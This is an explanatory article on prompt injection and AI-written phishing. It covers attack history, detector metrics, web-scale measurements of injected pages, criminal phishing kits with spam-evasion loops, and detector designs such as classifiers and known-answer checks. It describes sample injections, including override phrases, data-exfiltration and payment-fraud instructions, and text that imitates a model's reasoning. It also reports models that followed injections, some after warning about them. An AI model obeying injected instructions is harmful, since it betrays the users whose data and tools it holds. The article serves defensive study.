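# How language models and attackers' methods help detect prompt injection and AI-written phishing

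## What are prompt injection and AI-written phishing, and how is a detector judged?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The attacker writes text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's or developer's. Phishing is an older attack that targets people. The attacker sends a message that impersonates a trusted party to obtain credentials, money or access, and a language model can now write that message. Security teams try to catch both attacks with detectors, which are rules, classifiers or models that label an input as an attack or as benign. A language model can also be used as a detector.

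### One sequence of tokens

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a typical product, the text comes from several parties. The developer writes a system prompt, which contains the product's standing instructions, and the user types a request. If the product can search the web or open a mailbox, software fetches pages or messages and adds their text. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, including the tags that mark each part as system prompt, user message or retrieved content.

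Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older problem in which text that an attacker types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers stopped this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent defence. A model only predicts the next token and doesn't distinguish data from instructions, so he thinks a complete fix may never come.

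Current models are less ready to obey a web page than to obey their user, because developers train them on an instruction hierarchy in which the system prompt outranks the user and retrieved content has no authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) gave several models a web page to summarise that contained an ordinary injection, a hidden instruction to send a secret file. Most of the models sent the file in 0–2% of attempts, and one small open model did so in 26%. When the hidden text also imitated the model's own reasoning, the rate rose to 56–70% on every model.

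To find out why, the same team trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations instead of its text. They trained them on identical passages wrapped in different role tags, so that a probe could learn only what the tag contributed. They then put an entire short conversation about gardening inside user tags. The probes still gave passages written in the style of the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning and only 2% of being user text, so style outweighed the tag. The team also made 1,000 attempts to make an agent, a language model that can act through tools such as email, leak data. The attack succeeded in 2% of the cases where the probes measured least confusion about the source and in 70% of those where they measured most. This last result is a correlation. Better evidence for a causal link comes from rewording the imitation reasoning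 to remove its style but keep its argument, which reduced average success from 61% to 10%.

So models do separate instructions from data, but imperfectly, and researchers can measure how well. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) formally defined this separation for single exchanges and provided a dataset for estimating it from a model's outputs alone. *ASIDE* (2025), which tries to build the separation into the model's architecture, uses a test of this kind with 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs. The tester inserts an unrelated instruction into either the instruction part or the data part. A model scores well if it carries out the inserted instruction only when it appears in the instruction part.

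According to Ye and colleagues, a model can resist an injection either because it registers where the text came from or because the text resembles attacks from its training. Only the first kind of resistance should carry over to new attacks with unfamiliar wording, and they think current defences rest mostly on resemblance.

### An email assistant reads the morning's mail

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email. The model receives a single sequence containing the developer's system prompt, the user's request and the text of six messages, in that order. Five of the messages are ordinary. The sixth, a sale announcement from a garden centre, also contains a request for any AI assistant reading it to end the summary with a rhyme about tulips.

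The user did not want a rhyme, but the model might write one because developers train models to follow instructions, and the sentence is a clear instruction in the same sequence as the user's request. The injection has succeeded if the summary ends with a rhyme, and it has failed if the summary reports the garden centre's sale without a rhyme, perhaps mentioning that the message contained an odd request.

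The harm an injection can do depends on what the assistant can do. Making it write a rhyme is harmless, but OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a harmful attack by the same route. A user asks an agent to answer the overnight mail, and one of the messages leads it to look for bank statements and send them to the attacker. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker who can inject text has direct access to every tool the model can call.

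The garden centre's message is an indirect prompt injection, because it sits in content the model reads during a task, such as a web page, email or document. The sender never opened the assistant, whereas in a direct injection the attacker types into it. Among the many routes for indirect injection, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, list web pages that a search will bring up, code in public repositories, emails, and text that a user copies from a site and pastes into a chatbot. They also found that instructions on a page could work even when the person looking at it couldn't see them.

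People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get a model to produce something its developer has forbidden. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by whose intent the attack violates. A jailbreak violates the intent of the model's designer, while in a prompt injection an outsider violates the intent of the user, who is usually the victim. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), who complained that people kept using one term for the other, distinguishes them by how the attack is built. Under his definition, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack is prompt injection only if an application joins untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt.

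Writers do not yet agree on whether "prompt injection" includes jailbreaking. Pillar Security, a vendor, points out that two widely used threat catalogues, the OWASP Top 10 for language models and MITRE ATLAS, classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Anyone comparing detectors has to check which meaning a product or test set uses, because a detector that catches requests for forbidden information may be of little use against an injected instruction, such as a polite sentence about tulips, that contains nothing forbidden.

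### The first reports, 2022 and 2023

The security company Preamble privately reported prompt injection in GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Preamble first called the flaw "command injection" and used that name in a patent application. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022), an outside account by the security firm NCC Group, gives the same order of events, with Jon Cefalu reporting the flaw privately in May and Riley Goodside demonstrating it publicly in September.

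Goodside showed that text submitted for translation could make GPT-3 abandon the translation and write something else. The next day, 12 September, Willison (2022) named the attack prompt injection in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection. He hoped for a similar fix, an interface with separate slots for instructions and data. Four days later he wrote *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, and by April 2023 he had added a note to the first post saying that separate slots looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the existing kind of model. *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022), an early academic study, sorted attacks on GPT-3 by aim. Goal hijacking replaces the developer's task, and prompt leaking extracts the developer's hidden instructions. The study found that simple handwritten inputs could achieve both.

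Until then, most people had assumed that the attacker was the user. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues dropped that assumption and described indirect prompt injection, which they demonstrated on Microsoft's Bing Chat and code-completion tools, among others. They observed that when a model processes text it has retrieved from outside, it comes close to running a stranger's program. They also foresaw an email worm, an injection that arrives in one message and makes the assistant pass it on in others.

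### Phishing when a model does the writing

Attackers send ordinary phishing in bulk, but tailor spear phishing to one target with details such as a current project or a manager's name. In business email compromise, the attacker poses as an executive, a colleague or a supplier and asks for a payment or confidential data, sometimes from that person's real mailbox after breaking into it. Such a message may contain no link or attachment, so a detector has little to examine except the wording and the circumstances.

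*SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 56 studies of phishing by language models, divides a phishing message into parts. A notice about a suspended payment account, for example, has a pretext (the suspension and the impersonated brand), a requested action (verify the account), some pressure (a thirty-minute deadline) and something to act on, usually a link. A language model supplies the words for all of these. It writes fluently, so clumsy grammar is no longer a good warning sign. Given a target's public profile, it can fit the pretext to that person. It can also write in languages the attacker does not speak, and it can reword a message many times while keeping the intent, which makes the message harder to catch for detectors that look for known phrases.

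Tailoring a message used to take a person's time, so attackers kept spear phishing for valuable targets. With a language model, each further tailored message takes very little effort. It is easy to overstate how much this saves attackers, because they still have to register domains, get messages delivered and collect the stolen passwords. Chen and colleagues leave those operations out of their review. Many of the generation methods they cover are researchers' experiments, which are better evidence of what a model can write than of what criminals do with it.

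### Two readers of untrusted text

Both attacks put untrusted text in front of a reader who can act on it. OpenAI emphasizes this similarity and calls prompt injection a kind of social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving something away. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds and deals all day with strangers, some of whom lie. The employer doesn't expect the worker to spot every lie, so it caps the refunds the worker can give.

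The Decoder, a technology news site, calls the comparison misleading, and the two attacks do differ in some ways. A person who doubts a message can phone the supposed sender. A lure that fools one person may also fail on the next, whereas many users rely on the same model, and an attacker can test an injection on it from an ordinary account before sending anything. Unlike a phishing email, which has to look right to a person, an injection only has to change what the model does, and no person needs to see it.

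A crude prompt injection looks out of place, which helps a detector find it. An invoice, for example, has no reason to contain instructions for software. A fraudulent invoice, however, may match a genuine one word for word, and only facts outside the message show that nobody ordered the goods. This difference between injection and phishing seems to be shrinking. OpenAI reports that the most effective real injections increasingly read like plausible business mail, and that recognising them becomes as hard as recognising a lie, often without the context that would expose it.

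### Scoring a detector

Most detectors produce a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which an input is flagged. Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold can increase both and cannot reduce either. A detector that flags everything has perfect recall, so a recall figure means very little without its FPR.

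Neither number answers the question of the analyst who opens an alert, which is whether this one is real. That is precision, the share of flagged inputs that are attacks, and it depends on the base rate p, the share of all inputs that are attacks. Out of N inputs, pN are attacks, and the detector flags recall × pN of them. The other (1 − p)N are benign, and it flags FPR × (1 − p)N of those. Dividing the flagged attacks by everything flagged, N cancels:

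precision = recall × p / (recall × p + FPR × (1 − p))

The same relation is easier to read as odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = (recall / FPR) × (p / (1 − p))

The ratio of recall to FPR depends on the detector, while the last factor depends on where the detector is used. When attacks are rare, the last factor is tiny, so the ratio must be very large to make up for it. Recall cannot go above 1, so nearly all the possible improvement in the ratio comes from lowering the FPR.

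Many papers report F1, a single number that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. Because precision depends on the base rate, an F1 score from a test set with many attacks does not carry over to a mailbox with few. F1 also gives precision and recall equal weight, regardless of how much harm a missed attack or a false alarm does.

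For agents, the outcome of an attack matters more than how a detector labels the input. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts or tasks in which the attacker achieves their goal. Utility under attack is the share of legitimate tasks the agent still completes during an attack. Both measures are needed because an agent that refuses all work has an ASR of zero but completes no legitimate tasks.

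### Attackers who can try again

A detector's recall, which the formula treats as fixed, depends on the set of attacks, and an attacker may be free to write others. Any claim about a detector therefore needs a threat model, which is a description of the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters and internal states. At the two black-box levels, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, which include the model's numerical scores at one level and only its final answer at the other. Nasr and colleagues would not call a defence secure if a cluster of rented processors could break it in a day. They also assume, as cryptographers have since the nineteenth century, that the attacker knows how the defence works.

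A static test runs the detector on a fixed set of recorded attacks. It takes little effort to run, is repeatable, and works well for comparing detectors on known attacks. In an adaptive attack, the attacker, who may be a person or a program, revises the attack in response to the defence until it succeeds or the attempts run out. Nasr and colleagues consider static tests a flawed basis for claims of robustness, because attackers developed the recorded attacks against earlier systems and did not adapt them to the new one.

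A red team carries out such attacks with the owner's permission. ITPro reports that OpenAI's internal red teaming led the company to update the safeguards of ChatGPT Atlas, its browser with a built-in agent. In a purple team, attackers and defenders work through each successful attack together, change the detector or the system around it, and attack again.

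## How common are these attacks, and what do real ones look like?

Injected instructions appear on a few web pages in every million. Most are crude, and many come from site owners who want to annoy or repel the software that reads their pages. Attempts at theft are rare. These findings come mainly from two searches of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Both searches looked for known phrases, so they found crude injections more easily than subtle ones.

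### Google's scan of the public web

In April 2026 Google described its search on its security blog. Common Crawl publishes a snapshot of 2–3 billion pages each month, mostly static ones such as blogs and forums. The snapshot leaves out most social media because Common Crawl's crawler skips sites that require a login or forbid crawling.

In early trials, most of the text that looked like an injection was harmless text from research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. Google therefore checked for injections in three steps. First, a program picked out pages with phrases common in injections, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. Gemini, Google's language model, then judged the purpose of each passage and whether it fitted the rest of the page. Finally, people reviewed the results.

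Some of these prompt injections were jokes, such as invisible text that told AI assistants to change their tone. Others were meant to add context to AI summaries of the page, which Google considers benign. Businesses tried to make assistants recommend them over competitors. One elaborate attempt seemed to come from an automated tool for search engine optimisation, which means raising a site's position in search results. Many site owners told AI agents to stay away, but one tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading.

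Google found only a small number of attempts to steal data. It also found commands that would delete all the files on a user's machine if an assistant ran them, but thought these attacks were unlikely to work. Most of the attackers seemed to be individuals running experiments or pranks. Security researchers had published more advanced methods of data theft in 2025, but Google saw no significant use of them.

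Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025, but it gave no absolute numbers. Google expects attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated, because agents are becoming more capable and therefore more valuable targets, and because attackers have begun using agents to automate their work.

Forcepoint, a security company, published its own findings in the same week. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Forcepoint found attempts at payment fraud. One page contained the full details of a PayPal transaction, with step-by-step instructions for any agent able to make payments. Forcepoint also saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling, but this is weak evidence because anyone can copy an injection from a blog post. Neither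 company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

### Fifteen thousand injections

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives the numbers that Google's post lacks. The team searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot, 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections and found 27,860 matches. They sorted these into groups, inspected the doubtful ones by hand and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, so more than half of the matches were false alarms.

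The result is about 8 pages per million. At a base rate that low, even an accurate detector can flag far more clean pages than real injections. Suppose a detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. In a million pages, it would flag about 7 real injections and 1,000 clean pages, a precision of 0.7%. Agents don't visit pages at random, though, and attackers will choose pages that agents are likely to read, so agents could encounter injections at a higher rate.

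The team found more examples through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, bringing the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. Just 54 templates account for 95% of these injections. The most common, a request for random numbers, appears 3,504 times.

Khodayari and colleagues grouped the injections by apparent aim. The counts below add up to more than 15,387 because one injection can have several aims.

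| Aim | Injections | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems | 8,894 | 1,864 | Random or endless output; in 157 cases, a destructive command |
| Protecting content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 | No training on the page and no reuse of it |
| Exposing AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 | A telltale phrase in the reply, or a visit to a trap address |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Some other task, for no evident reason |
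| Promotion | 1,521 | 139 | Praise, citations or good reviews |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 | The system prompt or secret keys |

Both employers and job candidates have used prompt injections. One job advertisement included an instruction for AI assistants to begin any application by admitting that they were bots. A candidate's page contained instructions to give the candidate a perfect score and deduct five points from everyone else.

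Among the injections from Common Crawl, 81% came from the site's own operator, although indirect injection is usually described as a stranger planting text on someone else's page. Another 18% were in material that sites host for others, such as job postings, and 2% were in comments and similar user posts. It is debatable whether an operator who posts a notice forbidding AI training is an attacker. Security teams have to decide, because a detector that flags every such notice will raise many alerts about harmless pages.

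Many of the injections had been online for a long time. The team looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive, and 66% of the copies from a year earlier already contained an injection.

About 87% of the injections were invisible to a person visiting the page. Most of those were in places that a browser never displays, such as comments in the code, data intended for search engines, and HTTP headers (technical information that a server sends ahead of the page). Headers alone held 7,887 injections. Authors who put an injection in the body of the page usually gave the text the colour of the background, covered it with another element, moved it outside the visible area or shrank it. Khodayari and colleagues suggest that detectors use invisibility as a signal, since it does not depend on the wording.

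### How often models obeyed

The same team tested whether these injections work. They drew 100 distinct injections at random, took one page containing each, and asked 13 models to summarise the page in four formats. They then read all 5,200 answers.

| Format | What the model receives | Obeyed the injection | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The text with all markup removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
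| Snapshot | The structure of the page as a browser renders it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | The page's source code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | Everything the server sends, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Plain text gave the worst results, probably because it removes the evidence that a sentence was hidden, such as the source code that makes the sentence white on a white background.

The failures in the last column occurred when inputs were too long for some models to process at once. Khodayari and colleagues warn that a model that fails this way hasn't resisted the injection. But excluding failed runs raises the rate only to about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for raw responses, so failures don't seem to explain most of the gap. This correction is rough because the small models were both the most sensitive to long inputs and the most likely to follow injections. Also, only the raw response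 includes headers, so in the other formats some models may never have received the injection.

Small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, followed 8% of the plain-text injections, and the other groups followed 2.4–3.4%. The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, followed the injection in 0.6% of all their runs and pointed it out in 25%. In six runs, a model warned about the injected instruction but still followed it.

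These rates are for summaries, and they might be higher or lower for an agent with tools. Ye and colleagues measured similar rates for an ordinary injection, but much higher rates when the injection imitated the model's own reasoning. So the rates on real pages are probably low largely because the injections are crude, and they would be a poor guide to what a skilled attacker could achieve.

### Injection tools on criminal forums

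*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools to inject instructions into agents. Two surveys of criminal forums give this claim only limited support.

Bitsight, a security company, followed 16 forums from February to August 2026. Mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, rose by 67%, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026). That figure combines three topics, so it would include posts from a criminal who only wanted advice on running an agent. Bitsight also described forum members studying a campaign that spread malware through about 7,600 fake code repositories, more than 800 of which posed as add-ons for AI agents. Those add-ons are ordinary malware, though they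 endanger people who build agents.

Trellix, another security company, surveyed AI products on sale in the first half of 2026. @IT's *EDR回避も攻撃計画も「月額」で買える？* describes an attack planner, a tool for disguising malware, an unrestricted chatbot from $8 a month, stolen Claude sessions and a program for cheating in job interviews. None of these is a prompt injection kit. Trellix could not confirm that the attack planner works as advertised.

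Sellers on these forums have good reason to exaggerate, so their advertisements are evidence of what criminals would like to buy, not of what they can do. CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026) reports that researchers found Mistral-7B, a small open model that anyone can download, inside a service called WormGPT. They could not confirm that the service can write viruses that change their own code, as advertised. About 200 of its more than 4,000 registered accounts paid for a subscription. Help Net Security reports that a breach of WormGPT in 2026 exposed about 19,000 users. The figures may differ because more than one service uses the name.

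### TheMailer

Criminal tools for phishing are much more developed. Sellers have advertised a kit called TheMailer on a criminal forum since March 2026, at $3,000 to $6,000 for a lifetime licence. TechRadar's *While attackers use AI to create better phishing lures* describes the kit, based on research by Varonis Threat Labs. Buyers run it on their own servers and use their own access keys to connect it to commercial models, including Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek.

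The operator can type a short instruction for a model to write the email, or supply a genuine message from a business, which the kit turns into a template for impersonating that business. The kit's "Inbox Loop" then sends a test message and checks where it arrives. If it arrives in the spam folder, a model rewrites it and the kit sends it again. A "Remove AI patterns" option tries to remove signs of machine writing. The kit also sorts recipients by email provider to prepare different versions for Gmail and Microsoft. It can also produce an invoice with the recipient's name in the filename.

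The loop is an adaptive attack in which the attacker learns only whether the filter let the message through. TechRadar's *A CRM for cybercriminals* describes another kit, SpamGPT, that also sends test messages and reports whether they reached the inbox. TheMailer passes its own result to a model, which makes the next attempt without the operator's involvement.

TechRadar gives no success rate for the loop, so how well it works is unknown. The advertisements had attracted more than 24,000 views, but TechRadar doesn't give the number of buyers. One screenshot showed a list of 145,133 email addresses, mostly at Japanese businesses and universities, which suggests that someone was preparing a real campaign. Varonis was less impressed by the AI in Bluekit, a phishing platform with ready-made templates. Bluekit's drafts had a usable structure but still needed editing, according to Techzine's *Bluekit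 combines AI and phishing in a new all-in-one platform*.

### How much phishing does AI write?

One figure for 2026 puts AI-supported phishing at more than 80% of observed social engineering worldwide. Capital.ro's *Hackerii au găsit o metodă prin care pot păcăli milioane de oameni* first credits it to a report by the security company ESET, then to other, unnamed reports that ESET had mentioned. The article doesn't explain who examined which messages or what counted as AI support. A criminal might use a model to write the whole message, translate it or program the fake login page, and only the first two would affect the text that an email filter reads. Because the article gives no method, the 80% figure is weak evidence of how many phishing emails a model wrote.

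Other companies have inferred the use of AI from patterns they measured in attacks. Cofense, which analyses phishing, found that 76% of the links that began an infection in 2025 appeared only once across its customers, according to Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* (2026). Yet 94% of those links led to infrastructure that Cofense had seen before. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) reports that Huntress, a security company, found no two identical lures across hundreds of incidents in 2026 and took this as a sign of generative AI. Darktrace's *How AI is changing the phishing landscape* treats as signs of AI use a rise in the share of messages with novel social engineering techniques, from 32% to 38%, and in the share of long messages, from 27% to 33%.

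These changes are real and matter to defenders because a blocklist cannot stop a link that appears only once. But they are weak evidence of who or what wrote the emails. A simple script can produce a different link for every recipient and vary a message by swapping words in a template, and people can also write long emails.

Even when analysts study a single campaign closely, they may not be certain whether the attackers used AI. Microsoft's *AI vs AI* (2025) describes a password-stealing campaign that "likely" used AI-generated code to hide its payload. The analysts were judging code, which gave them more to examine than a three-line request for payment would.

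Sophos' *AI in the underground* seems to contradict the high estimates. Its researchers think only a limited number of criminals have added generative AI to their toolkits. Both could be right if a few services send a large share of the mail. Huntress links much of the recent growth in one kind of phishing to subscription platforms with AI built in, whose customers could send AI-written mail without knowing much about AI.

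### Attacks that nobody recognised

A more direct way to estimate the AI-written share would be to run a detector of AI writing over a large sample of malicious mail and correct for its errors. If s is the true share, the detector flags

flagged share = recall × s + FPR × (1 − s)

and solving for s gives

s = (flagged share − FPR) / (recall − FPR)

Here recall is the share of AI-written messages that the detector flags, and the FPR is the share of human-written ones that it flags. Researchers can measure the FPR on phishing emails from before language models were widely available, since people or simple templates produced them. Recall is harder to estimate. Suppose the detector flags 30% of the sample and its FPR is 5%. The true share of AI-written messages is then 33% if recall is 80%, but 56% if recall is 50%. An option like "Remove AI patterns" is meant to lower recall, and if it works,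 a researcher who keeps using the old recall will underestimate the share.

The sample is also incomplete, because a security company can analyse only the malicious mail that its filter caught or somebody reported. A message that fooled both the filter and the recipient may never reach an analyst.

The web scans have the same weakness. Manual review removed most of the false alarms, but it could not recover pages that the phrase search missed. Nobody knows what share of injected pages the phrases catch. If they catch half, the true rate is about 16 per million, and if they catch a tenth, it is about 80. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound and list what it would miss, including injections in other languages, injections inside images, and pages that a site shows only to AI agents. They also cite a report by the security company Palo Alto Networks that describes obfuscated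 injections in its own internet traffic data.

Google may have underestimated attackers' skill as well as the number of injections, because it began by searching for well-known phrases. An injection that read like ordinary business correspondence would never have reached Gemini or the human reviewers, and Google acknowledges that its method might miss uncommon wording. Its finding of low sophistication is convincing for the injections it caught, but there may be more sophisticated ones elsewhere, particularly in email and private documents, which no public archive contains.

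## How does a language model detect injected instructions?

Some detectors examine only the suspect text. Others give the text to a model and look for changes in its answers, its tool calls or its internal activations. The choice determines what a detector costs, who can run it and which injections it will miss.

### Pattern rules

Both web scans began with pattern rules, which are usually regular expressions that each match many variants of a string. These rules take almost no computing power to run, and anyone can see why a rule flagged a page.

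In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a deployed browser agent that screens pages with 25 regular expressions and a classifier built on a language model. In just over a year, they collected about 1.1 million different pages that either method had flagged, with the regular expressions contributing nearly half. Three large models then voted twice each on whether a page contained an instruction meant to divert an agent from its task. Only 5.3% of the pages received the four of six votes needed to stay in the collection. Even if the regular expressions had flagged all of those pages, nearly nine in ten of their matches would have been false alarms.

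Patterns also miss any wording their author did not foresee. Rules about form, such as one that flags hidden text, can catch some of these attacks, but plenty of hidden text is harmless.

### Fine-tuned classifiers

Developers build a fine-tuned classifier by training a small pretrained language model on labelled attacks and benign texts, adjusting its parameters until attacks get high scores and benign texts get low ones. Meta's PromptGuard, ProtectAI's detector and PIGuard all work this way. They can recognise reworded attacks that no handwritten pattern covers, if those attacks resemble the training examples.

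Classifiers can learn patterns as crude as handwritten ones. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, identified words typical of attacks, such as "ignore", by comparing word frequencies in attacks and ordinary prompts. They then had a language model write 339 harmless sentences containing such words. No open classifier they tested labelled more than 60% of the sentences as harmless. ProtectAI's classifier flagged a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning, and its internal weights showed that the word "ignore" had dominated the decision.

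To remove this bias from their own classifier, Li and Liu first trained it normally and then ran it on every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so each token that the classifier flagged revealed a shortcut. A language model wrote 1,000 benign texts containing the flagged tokens, and Li and Liu added these to the training data. Their check finds only shortcuts that depend on one token, so it would miss others that a classifier could learn, such as flagging a harmless phrase or a file format.

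Small classifiers can read only a limited amount of text at once. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PIShield*, dealt with this in their tests by cutting long documents into segments and flagging a document if the classifier flagged any segment. This increases the risk of a false alarm. If a classifier flags a benign segment with probability q, and its errors on different segments are independent, it flags a benign document of n segments with probability

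1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For q = 1% and n = 20, that is 18%.

A classifier also needs a threshold, and a threshold that works for one mix of inputs may be useless for another. In *From Detection to Decision* (2026), two versions of Prompt Guard missed more than 90% of the attacks in a mixed benchmark at their default thresholds.

### BrowseSafe-Guard's paired pages

Web pages are full of legitimate instructions, such as button labels and help text, and a classifier has to distinguish these from injections. Poorly chosen training examples can teach it to distinguish types of page instead. If most of the attacked pages are forum threads and most of the clean ones are news articles, the classifier can score well by recognising forums.

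Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this when they trained BrowseSafe-Guard, a pair of classifiers with 0.8 billion parameters each, one for text and one for screenshots. They took injections mainly from real pages, rewrote the page around each one to remove private information, and made two versions, one with the injection and one without. Both versions have the same topic, layout and legitimate instructions. For each pair, the training minimises

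L(x⁺, x⁻) = ½ [BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ · Softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))

Here x⁺ is the attacked page and x⁻ is its control, the same page without the injection. The classifier gives each page a raw score f(x), which can be any number, and p = 1 / (1 + e^(−f(x))) converts that score into a probability of attack. BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a wrong probability. It equals −log p when the correct label is 1 (attack) and −log(1 − p) when the label is 0 (benign), so it penalizes a confident mistake much more than a hesitant one.

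The last term compares the two pages' scores. Softplus(z) is log(1 + eᶻ), which is close to zero when z is very negative and close to z when z is large. The margin m is the amount by which the attacked page's score should exceed the control's, and λ sets the term's weight relative to the other penalties. If m is 1, Softplus gives 1.31 when both pages get the same score and 0.31 when the attacked page scores 2 points higher.

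The word "ignore" in a page's own help text appears in both versions and raises both scores by about the same amount, so it doesn't widen the gap between them, which comes only from features of the injection. The word also increases the penalty on the control.

The pairs are used only in training. Afterwards, the classifier receives one page and outputs one score. The text classifier also trained on a crop around each injection and the matching part of the control, but in use nobody knows where to crop because the location of any injection is unknown.

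Pairing does not remove every shortcut. In 24.4% of the pairs, the injection shares no language with its page, most often because the injection is in English and the page is not. A classifier could learn to flag the change of language. Most of the injections also came from pages that the browser agent's existing classifier or patterns had flagged, and an injection that escaped both could not enter the training data this way.

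### Prompted detectors

To build a prompted detector, a developer describes prompt injection in plain words, adds the suspect text and asks a general language model for a verdict. This requires no labelled training set, and the developer can change the definition of an attack by editing the description. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) describes a prompted detector that GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, uses to protect public-service chatbots.

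Their model must fill in a fixed form in order. It first sets aside any fictional, academic or technical framing to find the underlying request. It then assigns a provisional category, such as an ordinary work instruction or an attempt to bypass safety rules, and a level of harm. Next, it writes a critique of this initial assessment, considering, for example, whether a supposed attack might be a work instruction worded assertively. Finally, it gives a verdict with high, medium or low confidence. Software converts the verdict and confidence into a score from 0 (certainly safe) to 1 (certainly an attack) in steps of 0.2, so an operator can choose a threshold.

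The order matters because a model can't base its verdict on an explanation it hasn't written yet. On every model tested, the explanation-first prompt gave a higher F1 than OpenAI's guardrail prompt, which asks directly for a verdict and a confidence. The two prompts also differ in wording, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order. Turning on the models' built-in reasoning lowered F1 in every case.

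The form suits chatbot prompts but would probably work less well for indirect injection. A detector using it would class the garden centre's request for a rhyme as a harmless work instruction, unless the developer also specified where the text came from and what the user wanted.

Prompted detectors are also slow. In Le and colleagues' tests, the general models took 1.4 to 5.9 seconds per prompt, while PromptGuard and ProtectAI's classifier took 0.04 seconds on a laptop chip.

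Developers already train models to resist injections, but a separate detector can still help, even if it runs on the same model as the agent. Chen and colleagues found in their BrowseSafe++ tests that some models recognised an injection when told to look for one, yet followed it while carrying out a task. Using a separate detector assumes that it will judge the attacker's text without obeying it.

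Developers can combine several models. Le and colleagues took a weighted average of their scores:

mixture score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_N s_N

Here sᵢ is the score from model i, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. The detector flags the prompt if the mixture score exceeds a threshold. With six possible scores per model, two models can produce only 36 combinations, so Le and colleagues could find the best weights and threshold by trying a grid of values. Their best group of three reached an F1 of 0.90, only slightly above the 0.88 of the best single model. An extra model helps only if it correctly classifies prompts that the others get wrong, and every group of four did worse than the best three models within it.

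*CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025) divides detection among three models. One argues that the text is an injection, another argues that it is benign, and a third, the judge, reads both arguments and gives the verdict. In tests with three small open models, CourtGuard raised fewer false alarms than a single prompted detector but generally caught fewer attacks. Wu and Maslowski noticed that the single detector often assumed its conclusion in its opening words, while CourtGuard's judge almost always considered both possibilities. The judge may have let more attacks through because almost any injection has some innocent explanation, and a model assigned to find one will often succeed.

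### Known-answer detection

Known-answer detection exploits the weakness that makes prompt injection possible. The detector gives a language model a trivial task, which is to repeat a random secret string and ignore the text that follows, and then adds the suspect text. If the string is missing from the output, something in the text probably diverted the model. A model that reads the garden centre's message and writes a rhyme about tulips instead of the string has exposed the injection. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, use this rule:

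flag x if k ∉ g(s, x)

Here x is the suspect text, k is the secret string, s is the instruction to repeat k, and g is the detection model. The string is random so that an attacker can't tell the model to print it.

Liu and colleagues run known-answer detection on a separate model, which can check the text before the application processes it. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) object in *MELON* that known-answer detection finds an injection only after the attack may have succeeded, which is true of a version that adds the extra task to the agent's own prompt.

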